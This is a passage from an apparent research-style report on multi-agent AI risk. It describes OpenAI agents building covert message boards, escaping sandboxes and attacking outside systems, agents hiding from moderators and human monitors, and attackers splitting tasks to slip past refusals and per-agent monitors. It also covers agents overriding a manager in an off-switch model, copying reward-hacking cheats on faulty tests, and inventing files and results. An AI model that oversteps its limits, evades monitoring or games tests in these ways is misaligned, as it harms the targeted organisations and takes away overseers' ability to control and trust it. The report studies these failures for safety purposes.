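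That pattern is consistent with OpenAI's explanation but doesn't establish it. If agents scored better because of answers they got through improvised channels, training would have reinforced those channels even without the official tool. Training a similar model without the tool would be a better test, but OpenAI reports no such comparison. If OpenAI's explanation is right, developers face a trade-off, because training models to work in teams also makes them harder to keep apart.

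The test conditions also affected the agents' behavior. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions from its public products, and the tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI has since extended its isolation design to cover the services that sandboxes share.

Its description of the combination as rare deserves some scepticism, because agents built a message board on the package server both before and after OpenAI replaced the server. The first board grew out of requests for missing files in ordinary training tasks.

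### How far the evidence goes

OpenAI gave the outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts and invited them back twice when their data proved incomplete. The roughly 285 transcripts available earlier contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack, while the final set contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The investigation was independent only within limits that OpenAI set. It covered June 26 to July 13, and almost all the data came from July 7 or later. It did not cover the message boards that agents had used in training since May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or whether the agents had attacked anyone else. It also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, so that part of the explanation comes from OpenAI alone.

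OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They say they worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in the future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

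The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. Its mistakes included missing a large amount of data and reporting nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, which could make their conduct look more innocent or their teamwork more impressive. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

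These problems affect some findings more than others. The investigators' AI tools traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, so the broad picture of who wrote what is fairly reliable. The count of 700 attackers depends on how a model classified the transcripts, and the accounts of motive depend even more on its judgement. Nobody outside OpenAI could question the research model or rerun it under different conditions, and OpenAI says it has blocked its own researchers' access to the model as well.

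### The wiki posts

On September 4, members of the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, published evidence of another message board. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd et al., 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents on public websites. Most were on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German programming wiki that had received 20 edits in the previous decade.

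The agents were answering timed series of questions, usually five, by looking things up on the web. Their sandbox was supposed to let them read web pages but not write to them. They found a way around this, and in late May they began posting lists of useful links on a wiki. A human moderator cleaned up the wiki on June 2, according to a timeline by the blogger Simon Willison. On June 16 activity jumped, and agents made about 13,000 edits over the following week. They asked one another for answers and pooled their results. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup pages with names starting with ZZZ. On June 20, one agent posted a way around the sandbox's network restrictions, and another reported 14 minutes later that it had worked.

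The edits stopped on June 22, the day after the wiki received its first visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI, and resumed only briefly at the start of July. Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI had discovered the board and intervened. They could see only the agents' posts, not the reasoning behind them, and they identified the agents partly by what the agents said about themselves. They think this was probably a different swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the two were unrelated and that the wiki activity would not have belonged in a report on Hugging Face.

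The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, rejects that defence and argues that disclosure of such events should be mandatory. He also points out that these agents were doing harmless web searches, so a swarm can form without a hacking test or a task about software flaws. If the inference about OpenAI's visits is right, somebody at the company knew about one unsanctioned message board before the alert of June 27 revealed another.

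In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues saw little sign that agents were trying to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks. But agents on the wiki exchanged tips on concealing their behaviour from human monitors, Fortune (2026) reports. Independent researchers have since identified several more websites where agents apparently built by OpenAI posted messages or shared data, according to a later Fortune report (2026).

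### The Mythos 5 runs

All these agents came from one company, but a British incident makes it less likely that a flaw in that company's training explains every case. In late July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on a security challenge in simulated computer networks, which it ran 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the counts don't support a comparison of how often each model misbehaves.

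In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI also lists a behaviour closer to the events at OpenAI. An agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It added instructions for using accounts and materials it had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

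AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, so the behaviour didn't depend on a failure of the sandbox. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its first alert on July 28. It has found no evidence of real-world harm, and it can't yet say to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

Its explanation overlaps with OpenAI's. The challenge was hard, the agents were persistent, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe the rules allowed no solution. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so an impossible task can't be the whole cause. The virtual machines separating the agents from AISI's other systems held throughout, and the agents made contact on a public website they could all reach.

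## What can several AI systems do that one cannot?

A group of AI agents can succeed where a single agent fails, for three reasons. More agents make more attempts. Agents with different strengths can each take the part of the task that suits them. And agents that share partial results can build on each other's work. Isolation can take away the benefits of specialising and sharing, but not the benefit of more attempts, since a developer who runs a hundred isolated copies of an agent still gets a hundred tries.

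### A task with two steps

Suppose a task has two steps, and an agent completes each with a probability of 1%. A lone agent completes both with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. If a hundred isolated agents try, the chance that at least one of them completes both steps is

1 − (1 − 0.01²)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

If the agents share their results, different agents can complete the two steps. The chance that at least one of the hundred completes a particular step is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the chance that the group completes both is

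(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)² ≈ 40%

Extra attempts raised the chance of success a hundredfold, and sharing raised it about fortyfold again. The benefit of sharing depends heavily on the number of steps:

| Steps, each with a 1% chance | A hundred isolated agents | A hundred agents that share results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 1% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 25% |

With one step there is no partial result to share, so contact adds nothing.

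Contact between agents matters even more when they specialise. Suppose half the agents have a 2% chance at step one and no chance at step two, while the other half have the reverse. Their average ability is the same as before. No agent can complete the task in isolation, but if they share results they again have about a 40% chance.

Like the earlier calculation about pooling, this one assumes independent attempts and free sharing. It also assumes that agents recognise a correct result. Attempts by copies of one model are often not independent. In one experiment by Anthropic, 18 of 30 agents that started work together chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another, researchers asked a swarm of agents to each create something impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. The agents working on similar projects then ran into similar failures, although they could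 have warned one another. If the hundred agents in the example behaved like ten groups of ten, with each group succeeding or failing as one, the chance of success would be only 0.9% with sharing and 0.1% without.

Agents don't always make good use of what others know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases, but groups of the other models did in only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

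Here too, the fairer comparison is with one agent that works a hundred times as long. If that agent keeps its notes and varies its attempts as much as a hundred separate agents would, it has the same 40% chance as the group that shares. Compared with such an agent, a group's advantages are speed and any variety its members add.

### Safe models in harmful combinations

Specialisation can make two fairly harmless models harmful in combination. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, demonstrated this with models that are now long out of date. They imagined a person with access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak model that accepts them but often lacks the skill to carry them out. Many harmful tasks consist of a difficult but innocent part, which the person can give to the strong model, and an easy but harmful part,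 which they can give to the weak one.

Jones and colleagues tested whether AI models could produce working code with a deliberate security flaw, using 100 programming problems with three possible flaws for each. Claude 3 Opus wrote an ordinary program without being told about a flaw, and Llama 2 70B then edited the program to add one. The pair succeeded in 43% of cases, while neither model managed more than about 3% alone. Splitting the task made almost no difference when one model did both parts, so the gain came from using two different models.

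Other tasks were harder for a person to split. To write hacking scripts, the weak model made up three related but harmless tasks, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. This raised the success rate from 11% for the better model alone to 22% for the pair. In a third experiment, one image model drew a clothed person in an unrealistic setting and another edited the picture to remove the clothes. The pair produced a convincing image in 30% of cases, compared with at most 2% for either model alone.

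The 43% figure comes from the pair of models with the largest gain. Mixtral 8x7B, which was already better at adding flaws, rose only from 25% alone to 31% with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 judged whether the code worked, and a language model had written the tasks, so the exact rates deserve little weight. Jones and colleagues also did not try thoroughly to trick the strong models into accepting harmful requests, and acknowledge that better tricks might have worked better than the combinations on some tasks.

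The two models had no direct contact. The user copied the text from one to the other, so the developers could not have prevented the misuse by isolating their systems. Refusals didn't help either, because everything the strong model contributed was harmless.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) applies the same reasoning to monitoring. It describes a coordinating agent that sends each piece of a harmful job to a different subagent. Only the subagents' combined records reveal the harm, so a monitor has to read them together. A company that runs all the agents can merge their records chronologically, but if some of the agents belong to someone else, it sees only its own side of the exchange. Anderson writes that, to his knowledge, all current monitoring protocols follow agents individually.

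### The GTG-1002 campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected attackers who were splitting work in this way among copies of a single model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

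The attackers built a framework that divided each attack into small technical jobs and passed them to Claude subagents. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude that it was working for a cybersecurity firm that was testing defences. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from exploration to an actual break-in. At its busiest, the system made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic had first written "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.)

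Claude often overstated its findings. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check all its results.

In experiments by Jones and colleagues, splitting a task among several requests to one well-trained model achieved little because one of the requests was still openly harmful. GTG-1002 avoided this problem by making every piece look harmless and lying about the purpose. Its subagents did not know about the whole operation, which helped the attackers. An agent that could see all the jobs would have had a better chance of recognising the attack.

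Anthropic eventually noticed the campaign because the activity was so sustained. Over ten days it banned the accounts it identified and notified the affected organisations, and it has since been developing ways to investigate large distributed operations. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of cyberattacks, lists the campaign and describes it in similar terms. However, the evidence about the AI's role still comes from one company, which can see only what happens on its own models. Anthropic also did not compare the framework with a single agent doing the same jobs in turn. Working on several targets at once clearly saved the attackers time, but it is unknown how much else they gained from using several agents.

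### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic published a more direct comparison in August 2026, which gives less support to the idea that coordination adds ability. In it, 45 agents with a shared forum searched for flaws in 15 open-source projects. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The researchers compared this group with independent agents, each assigned a particular section of code.

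Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The swarm also processed more tokens, the small pieces of text that a model works with, using 27 million compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents. It still found more flaws per million tokens, about ten compared with three. But the independent agents had to look in the core code, and roughly half the flaws the swarm found were outside it. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the core code, the two methods needed a comparable number of tokens per flaw.

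The comparison is rough. Half of 266 flaws over 27 million tokens is about five per million, and the swarm spent some of those tokens outside the core code, so it may have had a modest advantage. But the forum was not the only difference between the swarm and the independent agents. The swarm's members also chose where to search, ran for a long time and built their own tools. A cleaner test would give both groups the same code, freedom and budget, but give only one group a forum.

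Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so the swarm missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found. Anyone who wants to find as many flaws as possible therefore has a reason to use both methods.

The result fits the table above. Finding a flaw that lies in one piece of code is close to a one-step task, because an agent that reads the right file can find it without help.

### When coordination should matter more

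Anderson argues that coordination helps more with real attacks than with finding flaws. An attacker usually has to combine several weaknesses, and agents working in parallel can do more before the defenders respond. One agent can also ask another to check its section of code for a particular kind of flaw. According to Anderson, current models rarely make such connections unprompted, even when they have the necessary knowledge and can follow the reasoning once prompted. Anderson offers arguments rather than measurements, but the OpenAI incident is consistent with them. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that pooling work amplified the agents' capabilities well beyond what one agent might achieve alone.

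Coordination also has drawbacks, which grow when agents depend on one another's work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) notes that larger teams do steadily better on some fixed tests, with a team of five reaching 89% on a set of short programming problems. On tasks that require sustained interaction with an environment, the overhead of coordinating and the spread of errors outweigh this benefit.

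Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Agents running older models often made conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoned the changes. In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still got most of their changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

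Coordination should therefore help most when a task has several difficult steps, time is short, and the result of each step is easy to check and pass on. A stolen password, for example, is a few characters long, takes a second to test, and is as useful to the agent that receives it as to the one that found it. Half-finished software has none of these advantages. This makes coordination a security risk, because an attack depends largely on small discoveries that are easy to pass on.

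Specialised, coordinated agents may come to outperform uncoordinated searches as models improve. Anthropic predicts this, and the progress from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 is some evidence for it.

### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

A property composes if a group always has it when every member does. Weighing less than 100 kilograms does not compose, which is why lifts have a limit on their passengers' combined weight. Many safety properties may not compose either. Price-fixing is an obvious example, since it takes more than one seller.

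*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves, with a minimal example, that two agents can reach a dangerous capability by pooling their abilities even when neither can reach it alone. The proof does not show how often combinations are dangerous in practice.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) argues that current safety methods, such as training, filtering and the review of past runs, each deal with a single agent or a single step. None of them establishes a minimum probability that a particular combination of agents will meet its requirements.

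#### Agents that would each accept being switched off

An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it and switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that corrigible agents can form a group that is not corrigible. The paper builds on an older model of one agent and one person. The agent can act, wait for the person's approval, or switch itself off. Acting has a value u, which may be negative, and switching off has a value of zero. Only the person knows u.

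If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth the average of max(u, 0) over everything the agent thinks possible. This is never less than the value of acting or of switching off, so the agent has a reason to wait. But real people make mistakes, and the model describes how erratic the person is with a number β. When β is close to zero the person nearly always chooses correctly, and when it is very large the person might as well toss a coin. If the agent's beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent is willing to wait exactly when

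|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

An agent waits if it is uncertain enough about its action and trusts the person's judgement enough. When σ and β are both 1, the limit for μ is 0.5.

Agrawal and colleagues then consider two agents under one manager, each controlling an advertising campaign. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of a shared budget and the second gets 60%. The table gives each agent's expected payoff, with the first agent's listed first.

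| | Second agent launches | Second agent waits | Second agent scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **First agent waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **First agent scraps its campaign** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Without the other campaign, each agent prefers waiting (an expected payoff of 0.49) to launching (0.48), so each is corrigible alone. With both campaigns, the agents expect 0.39 and 0.40 if both wait. But if the second agent waits, the first does slightly better by launching, with 0.41. The second then prefers to launch too, because it expects 0.10 from launching and only 0.03 from waiting. Once both launch, neither can do better by changing only its own choice. Both have overridden the manager, and both expect less than if they had both waited.

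Each agent launches its campaign because the manager might otherwise decide to run only the other one, which the agent expects to lose money.

The mean of 0.48 in this example is only just under the limit of 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues also show more generally that corrigibility composes, for any number of agents, if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. It can fail to compose once the actions affect each other's value. Suppose running both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15 to the sum. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign would wait if it were alone. If it expects the other agent to launch, its own launch is worth 0.55, which is over the limit, so it launches. Agrawal and colleagues report the same kind of failure with several other ways of combining the values.

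Expectations alone can cause the failure. In an earlier draft, Agrawal and colleagues described two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each side gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for human guidance and 3 if both act at once. A side whose system waits while the other acts gets 2. Each system does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

The model assumes that agents calculate their expected payoffs exactly, choose at the same moment and cannot communicate, but language models may not behave like this. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that communication could help agents agree to wait, although it could also let them mislead one another. The failure occurs without any messages, so cutting the channels between the agents would not prevent it, but separating the effects of their actions might. In the advertising example, giving each campaign a full budget could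 make the values additive, in which case the agents would wait.

#### AI organisations

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of real language models in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. The team included Erik Jones, who had led the 2024 work on combinations of safe models. This time nobody was trying to misuse the system. Agents with different roles worked together towards an ordinary business goal that conflicted with ethical behaviour.

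In ten of the 12 tasks, an AI consultancy wrote a business proposal for a client. Each of these situations was based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. For example, one client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that an actual lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. In the other two tasks, a team of coding agents built a news recommendation system and a system for deciding which patients to treat for sepsis. A single agent did the same tasks for comparison. Shen and colleagues scored the proposals against Anthropic's published principles for Claude, so "ethical" here means consistent with the developer's own standard.

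With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. Part of the difference arose because single agents refused more often, but about 78% of it remained when the researchers excluded refusals. An AI model had graded the proposals, so as a check, people rated a sample of 74 without knowing which system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the organisations an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents 0.72, compared with 0.42 and 0.85 from the AI grader.

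The transcripts suggest two causes. First, managers divided the work into narrow jobs, and an agent making financial projections did not consider whether the plan was ethical, whereas a single agent, which saw the whole problem, always did. Second, agents failed to correct one another. When consultants raised ethical concerns by email, colleagues ignored them and left them out of later emails. In the news task, one agent proposed a way of ranking articles that maximised misinformation, and another agent, which had already written a more balanced method, approved the proposal without comment.

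Narrow jobs had the same effect here as in the GTG-1002 campaign, but this time nobody intended it. The problem was too little shared information, so stricter separation within the team would probably have made it worse. Simple forms of review did not close the gap, and the shape of the organisation made little difference across 90 arrangements.

The choice of model mattered far more. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consultancy tasks and almost disappeared on the sepsis task. On the news task, the newer model improved single agents and organisations equally, so the gap stayed at 0.14. The two GPT models in the study showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics in both arrangements, and GPT-5-mini agents struggled with simple instructions such as sending an email in the right format. Better training of individual models can therefore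 nearly remove the gap on some tasks, but a developer has to test the organisation itself to find out which ones.

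## Does bad behaviour spread between AI systems?

The teams of Claude agents that wrote less ethical business proposals did so partly because their members did not challenge one another's bad ideas. An agent can also adopt another agent's bad idea as its own.

At least four things can spread from one agent to another. An error spreads when one agent builds on another's wrong result. A false belief spreads when agents repeat something untrue until they all treat it as settled. An attacker can plant an instruction for each agent to obey and pass on. Agents can also pick up norms from each other, such as the idea that cheating on a certain test is acceptable. These problems call for different remedies. Checking claims against the original source should stop errors and false beliefs, but it does little about norms, because an agent that copies another's cheating may have all its facts right.

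AI agents can behave alike without influencing each other, so similar behaviour alone doesn't show that it has spread. When Anthropic ran a writing workshop for agents, several agents in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. Anthropic discusses this as a failure of conformity, but agents in different runs presumably had no contact, so the most likely source of the title is the model they shared. To show that behaviour spreads, an experimenter has to change what one agent sees of another and keep everything else the same.

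### Errors and false beliefs

Suppose ten agents work in a chain, each using the previous agent's output, and each has a 2% chance of introducing an error. If no agent corrects inherited errors, the final output is wrong with a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and longer chains have a higher probability of error. If each agent corrects inherited errors half the time, the probability levels off at just under 4%, however long the chain is.

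False beliefs seem to have spread between agents in the AI Village, a project that the research initiative AI Digest runs in public. Agents built on different companies' models share a group chat and work towards long-term goals. In May 2025 the goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person, and about 25 came. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, the agents came to believe that they had compiled a list of 93 contacts, which had never existed. They spent hours searching their shared drive for it, and the model o3 reported checksums, which are computed from a file's contents, for files that weren't there. Several viewers tried to correct them. An organiser eventually told them that the sign-up responses they thought they had lost were imaginary too, and guessed that one agent had made them up "and then you all recorded it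 to your memory".

An AI model wrote most of that account, which carries a notice that it may contain inaccuracies, although the organiser's message is a direct quotation. The mechanism is better documented. Kozobarich explains in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that each agent in the Village regularly condenses its experience into a memory file, then shortens the file when it gets too long. This process keeps the conclusions but often drops the doubts attached to them. An agent that notices a discrepancy within a session can check its logs, but after several rounds of summarising it has only the conclusion, which other agents may have copied into their own files.

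Claims can also become more exaggerated as agents repeat them. The Village agents offered charities a tool for checking who was eligible for benefits, and Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the rejection as evidence of the tool's value. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other charities that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

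Human correction doesn't always help. Kozobarich describes agents that invented a document, spent a day looking for it, and believed they were being gaslit when people told them it did not exist. Their logs were evidence only that they had searched, not that the document existed. Because the Village is an uncontrolled setting, we can't tell from it how often this happens or whether a single agent with the same memory system would have done better.

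Anthropic has tested one part of the problem. In each trial, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based entirely on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies would eventually contradict the honest reports, but nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when the lies were frequent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

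Making agents more suspicious would improve these scores, but it could cause other failures. In one Anthropic experiment, only one agent in each group knew a decisive fact, so the others needed to believe a lone dissenter. Anthropic points out that a general increase in scepticism would fix agents' misplaced trust but make them more likely to dismiss such a dissenter. People avoid this trade-off with institutions such as reputations and courts, which agents mostly lack.

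### Copying a teammate's cheat

Some OpenAI agents cited their peers when they joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they might have joined anyway. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) separates peer influence from independent decisions with 17 experiments, all with plans fixed in advance. The experiments involved six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round in which it worked. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna accounted for 16,129 of the agents.

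Each agent received a programming problem with several visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for specific test inputs, and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault, while a dishonest one could write a program that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer it expected. Writing such a program is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

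In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds, with a shared file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. Of the agents that could see an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that could see only honest work.

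That comparison probably overstates the effect of copying, because agents may be more likely to cheat on some problems than others, which would put cheats and new cheaters in the same teams. Contact also can't explain all the cheating, since 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the shared file was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents that read the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. When Vaid removed it, team agents with an empty file cheated in 4 of 68.

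The stronger evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid controlled the file's contents. This table shows the share of agents that cheated, by how many accepted cheats they could see.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example did most of the damage.

#### Rejected cheats

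Marking a cheat as rejected reduced copying but did not stop it. In the experiments with automatic labels, most agents still copied a rejected cheat. Adding a note that said an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. But the cheats stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) went on to cheat.

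Agents may copy an accepted cheat because it looks like permission, or because it shows a method that works when every honest attempt has failed. The effects of the labels and of the sentence about acceptance both support the first explanation. Vaid also measured the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (being told that cheating was allowed). The score was 0.49 when the model saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without labels.

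The second reason more easily explains why agents copied rejected cheats. It also more easily explains why lone agents cheated in 12 cases out of 60, up from 4, when they saw a working cheat with no author or label. If the method matters as much as the permission, a reviewer should remove a rejected cheat from view as well as mark it. Vaid proposes this as a subject for future research.

#### New tasks and warnings

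In the same conversation, Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty file. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the increase in cheating therefore disappeared with the conversation, which suggests that operators could limit the carry-over by starting new conversations for new tasks.

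Honest agents could reduce cheating by speaking up, but warnings were less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. A warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another experiment, a single cheater in a file of six teammates led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings to 2. The cheats in both experiments were unlabelled. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% after the same warning about an unlabelled cheat. In a separate test with accepted cheats, a note that an honest agent left in the shared file made almost no difference.

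In most of these experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it begins. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test that the agents could not pass honestly. Agents might copy cheating much less on tasks they could complete honestly.

### Do some models resist?

All the OpenAI models that Vaid tested, and two small open models, cheated more when they saw a cheat that had been accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the experiments. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead, so it had evidently understood the problem.

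Models from more than one company can pick up cheating from another model's code. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models until they cheated habitually, then showed those models' code to 14 other models. The examples came from different tasks, so the new models had to apply the trick to new problems. In one version, the cheat was a configuration file that made failed tests appear as passes. After seeing five examples, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 74% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 73%. Claude Opus 5 did so in 16%, and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%.

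The form of the cheat mattered a great deal. Opus 4.7 used another version, which ended the program early and reported success, only 15% of the time. Hu and colleagues suggest this was because the configuration file looked like part of an ordinary test setup, while the sudden exit had no obvious connection with the task. GPT-5.5 was more likely to cheat after its first attempt failed and it received an error report, using the configuration file in roughly 15% to 25% of those tasks. Some of the weaker models probably had low cheating rates because they lacked the skill to carry out the cheat.

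Cheating also spread between models doing different jobs. When the cheating models wrote plans instead of code, models that had never seen a cheat sometimes carried out the dishonest plans. In other tests, a coordinating agent assigned each task to one of four programmers, and several coordinators favoured the cheater because of its record of passing. A coordinator can increase the other agents' exposure to cheating in this way without cheating itself.

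#### Emergence World

Emergence AI, an American company, has claimed that a model can behave differently when it is placed among other models. Euronews (2026) reports that the company ran five simulated worlds, each with ten agents, for just over two weeks. The rules banned theft, arson, violence, deception and hoarding. Agents had to earn energy, and could die by running out of it or by a vote of the others.

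The results differed widely by model. Whale Alert's *Study finds continuous AI agents in Emergence World developed coordinated arson* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash agents committed 683 simulated crimes over 15 days. The Grok 4.1 Fast world collapsed into violence within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents were almost entirely law-abiding, but many died because they neglected tasks they needed to survive. Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves but adopted coercive tactics in a world with other models. Emergence AI calls this shift "normative drift" or "cross-contamination".

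The claim is interesting, but there is little evidence for it. The study ran four single-model worlds and one mixed world, each only once, so chance could explain much of the difference. The Claude agents in the mixed world also had neighbours that stole and attacked, so they may have been responding to danger rather than learning a norm. A better test would put Claude agents in a world made equally dangerous by scripted events, or move them from the mixed world to one with only Claude agents to see whether they kept using coercion.

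### When does spread keep going?

If k agents see each case of cheating and each copies it with probability p, every case leads to k × p new ones on average, and cheating keeps spreading only if that number is above 1. Suppose p = 0.4 and ten agents are cheating at the start. If three others see each case, the average is 1.2 new cases, so the tenth round brings about 62 new cases and the total reaches about 320. If only two others see each case, the average is 0.8, so the tenth round brings about one new case and the total levels off at about 50.

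*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies a break-even rule to ideas passing between agents. If an agent has probability p of passing an idea to each contact, the idea spreads when each agent has more than 1/p contacts. When p is 0.4, the break-even point is 2.5 contacts, so cutting each agent's contacts from three to two is enough to stop the growth. Lowering p can also stop it. With three contacts, a warning that cut p from 0.4 to 0.3 would reduce the average number of agents each one passes the idea to from 1.2 to 0.9.

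Shared records make it much harder to stay below the threshold. If 256 agents read one file, each case of cheating has 255 potential copiers, and cheating grows unless the copying rate p is below 0.4%. Few of the rates in these experiments are near that low. An operator can reduce the potential copiers to three by splitting the file among groups of four.

An average above 1 doesn't guarantee an outbreak. With three contacts and p = 0.4, there is a 22% chance that nobody copies the first case, and a 56% chance that the chain started by one agent eventually dies out. A developer who runs a test once and sees no spread may have been lucky. Agents can also start cheating by themselves when the average is below 1. At an average of 0.8, each agent that does so leads to five cases in total, including its own.

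#### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid tested spread on a larger scale by building 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On one of the two problems, when the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

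On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

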